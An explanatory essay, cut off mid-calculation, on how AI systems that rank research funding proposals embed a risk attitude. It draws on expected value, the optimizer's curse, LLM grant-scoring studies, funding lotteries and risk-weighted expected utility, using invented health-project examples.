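# How an AI That Recommends Research Should Weigh Long Shots Against Likely Results

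## What a risk attitude is and where it enters a research recommendation

Research funders choose between projects that will probably produce a modest benefit and projects that will probably produce nothing but have a small chance of producing a very large benefit. How a funder chooses between them depends partly on its risk attitude, which is how much it cares about the spread of possible results, apart from their average. Funders have begun to use AI systems to rank proposals, and every such ranking reflects some risk attitude, even if the system's developers never discussed it.

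Stanford Impact Labs, which funds social science aimed at practical problems, built one of these systems. *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* (Michael Eddy, Andrés Felipe Rodríguez and Julia Spencer, February 2026) describes it. The funder receives more than 70 letters of interest a year. Normally a mixed group of academics, practitioners and staff reads them all against a shared rubric and picks about 15 for subject experts to examine. The AI system produces a ranking for that shortlist. Several agents, each an AI model with its own task, first write background analyses of every proposal, including literature reviews and surveys of existing work in the area. A final agent then uses these analyses to compare two proposals and answer the question "which of these two proposals is stronger, and why?" The team ran over a thousand of these comparisons and turned the results into a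 ranking with the Elo method, which is also used to rate chess players. Winning a comparison raises a proposal's rating, and it rises more if the other proposal is highly rated.

The exercise took two days and cost about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process. To check the quality of the rankings, the team reviewed four years of decisions on more than 200 applications. The AI picked out the proposals that the funder eventually paid for about as well as the human generalists had.

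That tests agreement with the funder's own past choices. The team concedes that there is no objective benchmark for the right shortlist. If past panels favoured safe projects, a system could pass this test by favouring them too. The AI also shortlisted slightly different projects from the humans. These differences may affect some fields or methods more than others, and the team cannot yet tell whether they reflect bias or better judgement. People still review every proposal, and Stanford Impact Labs told applicants about the AI pilot in *Stage 2*, its 2025–26 call for awards of $350,000 to $650,000, and let them opt out.

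It is unclear which proposal is "stronger" when one is a likely project, with a high chance of a modest benefit, and the other is a long shot, with a small chance of a very large one. In its *Investment Strategy*, the funder, Stanford Impact Labs, commits itself to a diversified portfolio "spanning a range of risk-return profiles", with some studies that build steadily on what is known and others that pursue uncertain questions with a high upside. The question put to the final agent doesn't mention this commitment, though the rubric or the background analyses may push the agent one way or the other. A comparison of two proposals is also poorly suited to judging the balance of a whole portfolio. The agent therefore has to interpret "stronger" for itself, and its interpretation affects how well long shots do.

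The gap is easier to see where the full prompt is public. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, ranked requests for time on neutron-scattering instruments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They had a language model compare every pair of proposals in each round. Their prompt asks for a judgement of "scientific merit" and tells the model to assume that each proposal has already passed an initial feasibility review. It contains no instruction about how likely a result is, how much the result would be worth, or how to trade one against the other. From the wins and losses they then computed a strength score *s* for each proposal, using a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

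P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

A proposal with a score of 3 should beat a proposal with a score of 1 three times in four. That is the chance of winning a comparison, not the chance that the research works. A proposal can get the same high score because the model rated it useful and nearly certain to work, or because the model rated it exciting but unlikely to work. A model that agreed perfectly with human reviewers would still need a way to weigh risk, though in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), the best model agreed with human reviewers less than they agreed with one another.

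Some funders have such an answer in writing. The UK Parliament put a risk attitude into the law that set up ARIA, a public agency for ambitious research. Under the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, ARIA "may give particular weight" to the potential for significant benefits from research that carries "a high risk of failure". The Act permits this extra weight but doesn't require it or specify how much to give. Even so, a ranking tool built for ARIA around the question "which is stronger?" would leave out this distinctive provision.

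### Expected value, risk, ambiguity and the QALY

The expected value of an option is each possible result multiplied by its probability, summed:

EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

A coin toss that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of £5.

Options with the same expected value can carry very different risks. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives three bets that each have an expected value of 4.5. The first is a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1. The second is a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third is a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 5.5 million and a loss of 1 otherwise. Someone who looks only at expected value has no reason to prefer any of these bets to the others. Almost everyone does have a preference, which reflects their risk attitude. A risk-averse person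 prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, a risk-seeking person prefers the gamble, and a risk-neutral person is indifferent. Ranking projects by expected value therefore means taking a risk-neutral attitude.

In science, the word "risk" has two senses, as Franzoni and Stephan (2021) point out in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*. An ethics board that asks about the risks of a study means possible harms, while a funder that wants "risky research" means research with a wide range of possible outcomes, including good ones. Risk attitude concerns this range of outcomes. In research the range mostly runs from zero upwards, because a failed project usually hurts nobody and just doesn't advance its field. Franzoni and Stephan compare the money spent to the price of a lottery ticket, which the buyer pays whether or not the ticket wins. By that reasoning, the bet with a million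 to lose is a poor model of a research grant, and a lottery is a much closer one, because research results are heavily skewed, with many projects that add little and a few that add an enormous amount.

Risk is also different from novelty. James Allison spent most of his career on antibodies that block CTLA-4, a molecule that weakens the immune system's attack on tumours. By the 2000s clinicians had grown sceptical of cancer immunotherapy and drug companies had lost interest, so continuing his old line of work was arguably a gamble. It led to a drug that US regulators approved in 2011, and to a Nobel Prize in 2018. By contrast, a systematic review that pools existing trials of a treatment can be valuable even though the researcher will almost certainly finish and publish it.

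All of this assumes that somebody knows the odds. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are unknown or disputed. Franzoni and Stephan illustrate it with two urns. One holds half red marbles and half black. One expert says every marble in the other urn is red, and another expert says every marble in it is black. A person who trusts the experts equally should put the chance of drawing red at 50% for both urns, yet most people would rather draw from the urn whose contents they know. Ambiguity aversion is this preference for known odds when the best estimates are equal. It is separate from risk aversion, since the possible prizes and the best estimate of the odds are the same for both urns.

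Comparing health projects also requires a common unit of benefit, usually the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health or a longer period in worse health, such as two years at half of full health. *Quality-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) in healthcare decision making* (Assefa, Feng and Mihaylova, 2026), a briefing for the UK Parliament, gives the example of Helen, an invented 55-year-old patient with a long-term illness. Her health scores 0.61 on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Without a new treatment, she would live three more years at that level, which comes to 1.83 QALYs. With it, she would live five years at 0.97, which comes to 4.85 QALYs, so the treatment provides a gain of 3.02. Health bodies also use QALYs to set research priorities, which lets them compare a surgical trial with a gene therapy programme.

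### Beliefs, values and the attitude to risk

Two people can rank the same projects differently for largely unrelated reasons. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate one of these, risk attitude, with a choice between restaurants. Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one. The fashionable one takes no reservations, and both think they have an even chance of getting a table there and are certain of one at the dull restaurant. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant and Kate books the dull one. They agree on the odds and on how good each dinner would be, and differ only in how they treat the chance of ending up with neither.

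The difference is harder to spot with research projects. Suppose a funder must choose between a 90% chance of 1,000 QALYs and a 2% chance of 100,000. The expected values are 900 and 2,000 QALYs. Three reviewers all choose the likely project. Anna thinks 2% is far too hopeful and puts the chance at 0.5%, which lowers the long shot's expected value to 500. Ben accepts the 2%, but the long shot's benefits would arrive decades later, and he counts benefits that distant at 40% of their face value, which lowers its value to 800. Chloe accepts every number and agrees that the long shot is worth more on average, but she still does not want to back a project that would fail 49 times out of 50.

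Anna's disagreement is about how likely the project is to succeed, and better evidence on how often such projects succeed could settle it. Ben's is about the value of the outcomes, so evidence on success rates wouldn't settle it. Chloe's is about risk, and neither new data nor a new way of counting benefits would resolve it. In a tournament of paired comparisons, all three are recorded as a win for the likely project. A system that learned from thousands of such verdicts could reproduce the reviewers' choices very well without anyone knowing whether it had learned pessimism about the odds, impatience, or caution.

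Some people think a risk attitude is part of how someone values outcomes. On that view, Kate values the two dinners differently from Nate because she also values knowing that she will eat. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whom Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, argues instead that two people may want the same things equally and still disagree about strategy, because one thinks it wiser to secure something moderately good than to make something very good merely possible. Clatterbuck and colleagues keep risk attitudes separate from the value of outcomes, mainly so that each can be examined on its own. A funder has a further reason to do so. Its QALY estimates come from health economists, who can defend them. If someone lowers the long shot's 100,000 out of caution without saying so, readers can't separate the health estimate from the adjustment for risk.

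### Five projects

Suppose a health research funder is considering five proposals, each costing £10 million. The figures are invented and simplified. Each project delivers either its full benefit or nothing, whereas real research often produces useful by-products.

| Project | Chance of success | QALYs if it succeeds | Expected QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 2% | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Unknown odds | 0.5% to 5% | 60,000 | 300 to 3,000 |
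| Likely | 90% | 1,000 | 900 |
| Severe disease | 50% | 1,200, all to people with a severe disease | 600 |
| Rescue | 30% | 400, as 10 for each of 40 named patients | 120 |

NICE, which decides which treatments the health service in England should fund, has used a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026, according to the briefing from POST, Parliament's science office. At that price, £10 million buys about 290 to 400 QALYs. The comparison is loose, since patients gain nothing from a discovery until somebody also pays for the treatment, but it shows that Rescue is an expensive way to produce health and that most of the others look cheap.

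By expected value, the order is Long shot, Likely, Severe disease, Rescue. Unknown odds comes first if its chance of success is 5%, and fourth, ahead only of Rescue, if the chance is 0.5%. The midpoint of that range, 2.75%, gives it an expected 1,650 QALYs and second place, but using the midpoint is already a decision about how to handle ignorance.

The rest of the order depends partly on the estimates. Long shot ranks above Likely only while its chance of success stays above 0.9%, and few people can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 0.9% one. The order also depends on the rule for risk. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 300 QALYs for Likely and 14,000 for Long shot, which is seven times Long shot's own average. A rule that penalises spread heavily enough will rank Likely first, while a risk-neutral rule will ignore the spread. A project that looks reckless alone can look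 ordinary as one of a hundred, so the order may change again if the funder judges its whole portfolio at once.

Other choices concern who benefits. The table counts every QALY equally, whoever receives it. A funder that gives extra weight to people who are worse off would need to multiply the gains from Severe disease by more than 1.5 to rank it above Likely, and by more than 3.3 to rank it above Long shot. Many people also feel a duty to save identifiable people in immediate peril, such as the 40 patients in Rescue, but a funder acting on that duty would need to multiply their gains by 7.5 to match Likely, and by almost 17 to match Long shot.

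It isn't obvious who should make each of these choices. The funder's money is at stake, taxpayers or donors supplied that money, and patients live with the results. The designer, who builds the AI and sets its objective and defaults, may make the choices before any of them has seen a ranking, perhaps with a single word like "stronger". If the AI is supposed to follow the risk attitude of one of the others, the designer needs a way to find out what that attitude is and to check that the finished system follows it.

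## Estimating chances and payoffs before applying any attitude

Someone has to estimate Long shot's 2% chance and its payoff of 100,000 QALYs before anyone can apply a rule for risk. If the person or model making the estimates has already lowered the 2% out of caution, a cautious funder will count caution twice, and a bold funder will get an overly cautious ranking without knowing why.

Franzoni and Stephan propose a way to estimate chances and payoffs separately. Reviewers answer five questions about a project, and a formula combines their answers, so they never give it an overall mark. The running example is IceCube, a neutrino telescope under the ice at the South Pole. Neutrinos are particles that have almost no mass and pass through nearly everything, so they reach Earth undisturbed from very distant events. The physicist Francis Halzen proposed the detector in 1987, and construction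 finished in 2010.

### Five questions about a project

Reviewers begin with what the project could find. A test of a single hypothesis has two possible results, while a first look at an unexplored part of nature has many. IceCube, for example, might have detected any number of neutrino sources beyond the solar system, or none.

Then they ask what else the project could find. By-products are partly predictable, since they tend to come from projects that build new instruments or have awkward practical problems to solve. IceCube needed very clear ice, because air bubbles scatter the faint light that signals a neutrino. The team expected clear ice about 500 metres down, but it was about 1,000 metres deeper. The sensors the team had already sunk into bubbly ice were no use for their original purpose, but they made an extremely sensitive detector of supernovae (exploding stars). The drilling also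 taught glaciologists about deep ice. A review that pools existing trials, by contrast, seldom produces anything beyond the answer to its original question.

The chance of success takes two questions. One is how likely the method is to work. For IceCube that meant drilling deep enough and fast enough, at the South Pole, and hoping that light travelled through the ice as the theory required. "It's pretty clear we had no idea what we were doing," Halzen said later. The other is how likely nature is to cooperate, since a perfect detector records nothing if no suitable event sends neutrinos its way. Here the team could calculate a probability, using data from earlier experiments. A project needs both kinds of luck, so the two chances multiply:

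*P* = *p* (the method works) × *q* (nature cooperates)

A long shot's 2% chance of success might be the product of a 10% chance that a new way of delivering a gene works and a 20% chance that the gene drives the disease. Splitting the estimate lets experts challenge the part they know about. If a geneticist raises the 20% to 40%, the project's chance doubles to 4%.

The last thing to estimate is the value of the finding, which depends partly on whether it would be a first discovery or a repeat. In 2018 IceCube traced a neutrino to a blazar, a galaxy that fires a jet of matter towards Earth. Astronomers prized the result because they had previously identified only one source of neutrinos outside the solar system, a supernova in 1987.

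Franzoni and Stephan suggest scoring value on a scale such as 0 to 100, but this can mislead a health funder. Long shot's benefit is 100 times Likely's, so if Long shot gets 100, Likely must get 1. A reviewer who treats the scale like exam marks might instead give them 95 and 30. Multiplied by the chances of success, those scores become 1.9 for Long shot and 27 for Likely. Likely then wins by a factor of 14, although Long shot is ahead by more than two to one in expected QALYs. Asking reviewers to estimate QALYs directly avoids the problem.

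The protocol also requires reviewers who know enough to give meaningful odds. That rules out some very new research, which the economists say included IceCube when Halzen first proposed it.

### Adding up the answers

For a project with one possible result, the score is value times probability. Many projects have a main result, with value *u*₁ and probability *P*₁, and a by-product, with value *u*₂ and probability *P*₂. For these Franzoni and Stephan print the following formula:

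*Y* = *u*₁*P*₁ + *u*₂*P*₂ + (*u*₁ + *u*₂)*P*₁*P*₂

The last term shouldn't be there. The protocol asks reviewers for the overall chance of each outcome, and those chances already cover the case in which both occur. Writing out the cases shows this. If the outcomes are independent, the project can deliver only the main result, only the by-product, both, or nothing:

*u*₁*P*₁(1 − *P*₂) + *u*₂*P*₂(1 − *P*₁) + (*u*₁ + *u*₂)*P*₁*P*₂ = *u*₁*P*₁ + *u*₂*P*₂

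The printed formula counts the joint case twice. Two certain outcomes worth 50 each should score 100, but the formula gives 200. The short sum on the right is correct even when the outcomes are not independent, as long as their values add. The same formula appears in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023), which credits it to the published journal article, and in *Funding risky research* (Franzoni, 2023), a set of lecture slides, so the error is not confined to one draft.

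The error matters because it isn't neutral between projects. The extra term is large when both probabilities are high, so it helps safe projects most. Here are two invented ones:

| Project | Main result | By-product | Correct sum | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% chance of 10 | 50% chance of 4 | 11 | 17.3 |
| Risky | 2% chance of 100 | 50% chance of 20 | 12 | 13.2 |

The risky project should rank slightly ahead, but the printed formula ranks it well behind. This works against the method's purpose, which is to stop reviewers from neglecting risky research, and any ranking system that copied the formula would have the same bias against risky projects. Deleting the formula's last term corrects the error.

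A deeper objection is that the numbers look more exact than they are. Stirling (2023) replied to the published article with *Against misleading technocratic precision in research evaluation and wider policy*. A reviewer's guess of 2% does look just like a measured 2%. But a reviewer who gives only an overall mark has made the same guess without writing it down, so nobody can dispute it. The lack of evidence is a more serious problem. As of 2023 no funder had used the protocol, so nobody knew whether it would change decisions.

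### What a single score can hide

Franzoni and Stephan compare their protocol with the scoring used in 2022 by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 9 on significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment, then gave an overall impact score, weighing the five marks however they liked. Nobody asked them to estimate the probability of success. A reviewer who thought a project valuable but unlikely to work could give it a poor score, and the form would not show whether the reason was low value or low odds.

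When NIH was funding work on the structure of proteins, which requires a crystal of the protein, applicants learned that reviewers wanted them to have the crystal already. The saying was "no crystal, no grant". Scientists with an existing grant could use some of it to grow the crystal before applying, but those without a grant could not.

Franzoni tells the story of Katalin Karikó, whose work on modified RNA later made the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 possible. At the University of Pennsylvania she submitted more than 20 proposals without success. A review of one that failed in 2007 found a "high likelihood" that the experiments "will not work". That may have been a fair estimate at the time, and a single famous success can't show otherwise. But the quoted comments include nothing about what the experiments would be worth if they did work.

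Broader evidence points to the same habit. Franzoni and colleagues examined 2,105 reviews for a Swedish funder, which asked for marks on technical quality, relevance to society and the applicant's qualifications. In the overall score, technical quality carried a weight of about 0.60 and relevance only 0.27. In the mock evaluations that *Peer review* describes, a proposal's risks predicted its score more strongly than its strengths did, but the reviewers' own tolerance for risk didn't predict their scores. So the discount may come from reading proposals for faults, rather than from an attitude that reviewers hold and would defend.

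Discussion can make this worse. In an experiment that Stephan and Franzoni cite, panel members tended to lower their scores when they learned that a colleague had given a lower one, but did not raise them when they learned that a colleague had given a higher one.

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the largest study, which covers the renewal of more than 100,000 NIH grants between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed risky grants at markedly lower rates, whether the researchers measured risk by extreme results, disruptiveness, a change of direction or distance from the rest of the field. This is consistent with the other evidence, but it doesn't quite prove that NIH made a mistake, since risky work may have produced fewer results by the time of renewal.

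An AI can inherit the problem through its instructions. The prompt in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* follows the UK funders' published criteria, so the model is asked to consider importance and feasibility and then give one score. A designer who wants the model's estimate of the chance of success has to request it separately.

### Why the highest estimates disappoint

Even if reviewers' estimates are right on average, a funder that picks the projects with the highest estimates will be disappointed. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain why in *The optimizer's curse*. An estimate can be high because the project is good or because the reviewer overestimated it, and picking the highest estimates selects for both.

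Their simplest example, which the *Optimizer's curse* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum reproduces, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a funder who trusts it expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. With a hundred worthless options, the highest estimate would average about 2.5. An AI that makes it easy to score thousands of proposals therefore makes the curse stronger.

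Real differences between the options reduce the funder's expected disappointment, though less than Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper suggested. Their 2007 correction fixes an error in the paper's simulation. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the funder picks the best option 73% of the time and should still expect to be disappointed by 0.54, not the 0.22 reported in 2006.

A statistician who co-wrote a similar paper in 2007 argues in a blog post, also called *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), that the curse is a problem with the forecast, since someone who picks the highest estimate may be choosing perfectly well but expecting too much. That is fair when all the estimates are about equally noisy. When some are much noisier than others, as estimates for long shots usually are, the choice suffers too, because the noisier estimates are more likely to come out highest by luck.

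An invented pool of 820 long shots shows how large the effect can be. In truth 20 of them have a 2% chance of success and the other 800 have a 0.5% chance. Reviewers judge the 20 correctly. With the 800 they make errors that cancel out: they put 160 of them at 2% and the remaining 640 at 0.125%, which averages exactly 0.5%. Nobody is biased. Now take every proposal that the reviewers scored at 2%. There are 180, and the expected number of successes among them is

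160 × 0.005 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2

That is 1 success in 150 projects, rather than the 1 in 50 the scores implied. If Long shot comes from a pool like this, it is worth 100,000 ÷ 150, or about 667 QALYs. Likely, at 900 QALYs, is then the better project on expected value alone, without any added caution.

The standard remedy, which both the 2006 and the 2007 papers use, is Bayesian. It pulls each estimate towards the average for similar projects, and pulls noisy estimates harder:

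corrected estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × average of similar projects

*w* = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

*V* is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the true values across similar projects, and *E* is the variance of the reviewers' errors. In the pool of 820, *w* is about 0.09 and the average chance of success is about 0.54%, so a score of 2% shrinks to 0.67%, the same 1 in 150 as before. Likely's 90% would usually shrink much less, because a modest extension of proven work has closer precedents.

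This correction is part of the estimate. The funder that marks Long shot down to 0.67% doubts the odds, as Anna did in the earlier example, rather than disliking the gamble, as Chloe did. A funder that makes the correction and then adds a penalty because "long shots always disappoint" counts the same disappointment twice. The table of five projects should list Long shot at 2% only if somebody has already corrected that figure.

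The right average is hard to find. A funder would need records of what its reviewers predicted and what then happened, and for long shots it would take a long time to learn much from them. If reviewers give each of 150 projects a 2% chance, about three will succeed if the reviewers are good and about one if they are badly overoptimistic, but luck could easily produce either result.

### How well people and models judge proposals

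The size of the correction depends on how noisy the judgements are, and they are very noisy. In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found low agreement among 43 reviewers assessing 25 NIH applications.

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* reports a larger measurement of agreement, from 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put proposals in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.24 between individual reviewers and 0.38 between members of the funding panels. However, panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so some of their agreement probably came from reading the same reviews.

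Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model that anyone can download, was the best of six AI models. The researchers averaged ten of its scores for each proposal.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Reviewer with reviewer | 0.24 |
| Model with reviewers' average | 0.26 |
| Model with individual reviewer | 0.19 |
| Panel member with panel member | 0.38 |
| Model with panel's average | 0.17 |
| Model with individual panel member | 0.14 |

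The fair comparison is 0.19 against the reviewers' 0.24, because the 0.26 is inflated by averaging, which removes noise from the reviewers' scores. Given two proposals, the model would pick the one with the higher average human score 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A better system might do better, since these models saw only two sections of each application and were much smaller than the strongest models of 2026. But ranking applications is easier than estimating how much they differ in value. The model's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 on a six-point scale, compared with about 0.8 for the human scores. This narrow spread does no harm if the funder only needs a ranking. Calculating expected value also requires magnitudes, which scores that all fall between 4 and 5 don't provide.

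*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, the model had to say which proposal experienced researchers preferred. To get reliable labels, the team had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only judgements they held with strong confidence. Even then, the team estimates human agreement at 77%. Fable 5 scored 60%, which is only just distinguishable from guessing because the small number of pairs gives a margin of error of about ten points either way.

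One commenter on the *TASTE* post objected that neither the people nor the model had a proper chance. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said the model did little reasoning and no web searches. The objection may well be right.

Noise tends to average out over many proposals, whereas bias accumulates. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two models score 73,489 published articles from 15 health and life science journals and looked for words more common in the high-scoring half. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the high-scoring articles and 3.2% of the low-scoring ones. Words related to genes and cells were also more common in the high-scoring half. Words related to questionnaires, patients and students were more common in the low-scoring half, with "questionnaire"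 appearing in 5.3% of those articles and 1.8% of the high-scoring ones.

Thelwall can't rule out that the virus papers really were better, but argues that at least one of the two models is biased. Gemma 3 27B scored the same articles and rated machine learning relatively higher. If both models tracked true quality, the differences between their scores wouldn't depend on topic, but they do. Each model's relative scores for topics also shifted when it was given the full article instead of the title and abstract, though the research was the same.

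These were finished articles, and proposals may differ. Still, a health funder has particular reason to worry, because topic and risk are correlated. Many long shots are about genes and cells, while many projects likely to succeed involve following patients or sending out questionnaires. A model biased toward molecular biology would push long shots up the ranking, and the funder could easily mistake that bias for a willingness to take risks.

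The UK study and *TASTE*, like Stanford Impact Labs' check of its own system, measured agreement with people, not whether the research succeeded. A model could forecast results better than the experts and still score poorly on both.

### Drawing lots when the estimates are too close

If reviewers can't tell the proposals near the funding line apart, a funder can choose among them at random. Stephan and Franzoni describe partial lotteries, in which the funder pays for the top-scoring proposals, rejects the bottom ones and draws lots among those in the middle. The Swiss National Science Foundation has used a partial lottery for postdoctoral scholarships.

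The Swiss approach uses statistics to decide which proposals enter a lottery. Rachel Heyard and colleagues, who developed it, estimate each proposal's rank with a margin of error, adjusting for how harshly each reviewer marks. Proposals whose whole margin lies above the funding line are funded, those whose whole margin lies below it are rejected, and those whose margin straddles it enter the lottery. The noisier the reviewers' scores, the more proposals are left to chance.

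Lotteries might also help long shots. A proposal can land in the middle because every reviewer found it average, or because some loved it and others hated it. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that agencies typically decide on a simple average of the reviews, which treats the two cases alike. A panel discussion then tends to reject the divisive proposal, because one determined opponent is enough to sink it. In theory, a lottery gives it the same chance as the others in the middle, but Stephan and Franzoni admit that almost nobody has tested whether lotteries help long shots.

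A more direct method is the golden ticket, which lets each panel member fund one proposal whatever the others think. Denmark's Villum Foundation gives out 15% of its budget this way in one programme, and about half of the winners would not have been funded on their scores alone.

A strict believer in expected value would object to lotteries because even a slightly better guess beats chance. On this view, if the best estimate is 900 QALYs for one project and 850 for another, the funder should choose the first, however wide the margins of error. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* similarly suggests that AI scores might replace the random draws some funders now use. The scores are right 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a random draw.

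An AI model's guess is probably worth having for a single close call, but its errors across many close calls are not independent, as a lottery's are. If one model settles every close call and slightly favors genetic studies over questionnaire studies, it will settle most of them the same way, and over several years the funder will have changed what kind of research it supports without deciding to. A funder with hundreds of close calls should therefore either check the model for topic bias first or draw lots.

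A lottery suits proposals that are alike as far as anyone can tell, so it is a poor fit for Long shot and Likely. Likely will probably help some patients, while Long shot will almost certainly help none. The Swiss test might still put them in the same lottery, because their expected values could be similar. Long shot's chance of success is anywhere between 0.67% and 2%, which gives it an expected value of 667 to 2,000 QALYs, and Likely's 900 falls inside that range.

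## Weighing one long shot against one likely project

Suppose the funder has £10 million left, enough for Likely or Long shot but not both. Likely offers a 90% chance of 1,000 QALYs, and Long shot offers a 2% chance of 100,000, with the 2% already corrected for over-optimistic reviewers. Choosing between them requires a rule, and the rules that philosophers and economists defend do not all lead to the same choice.

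### Expected value and diminishing value

Long shot has the higher expected value, at 2,000 QALYs to 900, so it is the choice that maximises expected value. Under this rule, halving the chance of success cancels out doubling the benefit, and every patient's gain counts equally, whether it comes from a safe project or a risky one. Awkwardly, the rule can recommend a project that will almost certainly fail. *Expected Utility Maximization*, a guest essay on utilitarianism.net, defends this, arguing that the best choice can be one that will predictably lose. The funder here is making only one bet, so the common defence that wins and losses average out over many independent bets doesn't apply.

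Expected utility is a more flexible rule. It replaces each benefit *x* with a number *u*(*x*), its utility, before averaging:

EU = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ)

If each extra unit of benefit adds less utility than the one before, the rule favours safer options. If utility is the square root of QALYs, for example, Likely scores 0.9 × 31.6 = 28.5 and Long shot scores 0.02 × 316 = 6.3. More generally, Likely scores higher whenever 100,000 QALYs have less than 45 times the utility of 1,000, because its chance of success is 45 times as high.

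QALYs that go to different people don't diminish in value the way money does. An extra £1,000 pays for a poor person's food and rent but changes very little for a millionaire. The last patient whom Long shot cures gains as much as the first, however many others the treatment has already helped. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) makes the same point about lives, arguing that one more life is worth the same no matter how many already exist.

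The result also depends on where the funder starts counting. Suppose other spending produces 10 million QALYs whatever the funder does. If each extra QALY is worth less as the total grows, the funder should take the square roots of 10,001,000 and 10,100,000 and compare each with the square root of 10 million. Long shot's benefit if it succeeds is then 99.8 times Likely's, and after accounting for each project's chance of success, Long shot wins by more than two to one. The square root favoured Likely only because the funder counted from zero and left out the QALYs from other spending.

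A funder may value a second success less than the first because one might be enough to protect next year's budget. But that reason concerns the funder's own interests, and patients could fairly object to it.

So a funder that accepts the estimates and still prefers Likely can't easily defend the preference by saying that later QALYs matter less. It has to say that it dislikes the gamble itself. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains that in expected utility theory, *u* can bend even if value doesn't, and the bend then represents pure aversion to risk. But the theory permits only some kinds of risk aversion, and a famous pair of choices shows that it forbids a very common one.

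### What expected utility forbids

The main argument for expected utility starts from four conditions on preferences, or axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets them out for lotteries, meaning options with known chances:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
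- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** if B falls between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of the two is better.

Anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility for some *u*. This result depends mainly on independence, which implies that a funder who prefers Likely to Long shot should still prefer Likely when a coin toss will decide whether the chosen project goes ahead.

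Independence looks harmless, yet most people violate it. The economist Maurice Allais published the classic demonstration in 1953. Imagine drawing one ticket from a hundred, with prizes in millions of dollars:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Clatterbuck and colleagues report that most people prefer A to B and D to C. Many feel that it is foolish to give up a certain million for a small chance of five million, but that if they will probably get nothing anyway, they may as well try for the larger prize.

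No utility function fits both preferences. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1, and $5 million has a utility of *x*. Preferring A to B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10*x*, so *x* must be below 1.1. Preferring D to C requires 0.10*x* > 0.11, so *x* must be above 1.1. The diminishing value of money can't reconcile the two preferences, because *x* could already be any number.

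Defenders of expected utility think most people are making a mistake here. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C. People who choose A and D can answer that those tickets matter because they determine whether there is a guarantee to lose. Choosing B over A means giving up a guaranteed million, but neither C nor D guarantees anything.

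### Buchak's rule

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows the Allais choices. The rule starts with the worst result, which the decision-maker is sure to get at least. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the chance of getting at least that much. With results ordered from worst to best, and *P*ᵢ as the chance of getting *x*ᵢ or better:

REU = *u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*P*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)]

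The function *r* rises from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the rule is the same as expected utility. If *r*(*p*) is lower than *p*, as with *r*(*p*) = *p*², uncertain improvements count for less and the rule is risk-averse. Because *r* represents the attitude to risk, *u* can simply be the number of QALYs.

An Allais choice in QALYs shows the difference. Replace $1 million with 1,000 QALYs and $5 million with 2,000. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², option A is worth 1,000. Option B has a 99% chance of at least 1,000 QALYs and a 10% chance of 1,000 more:

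0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1

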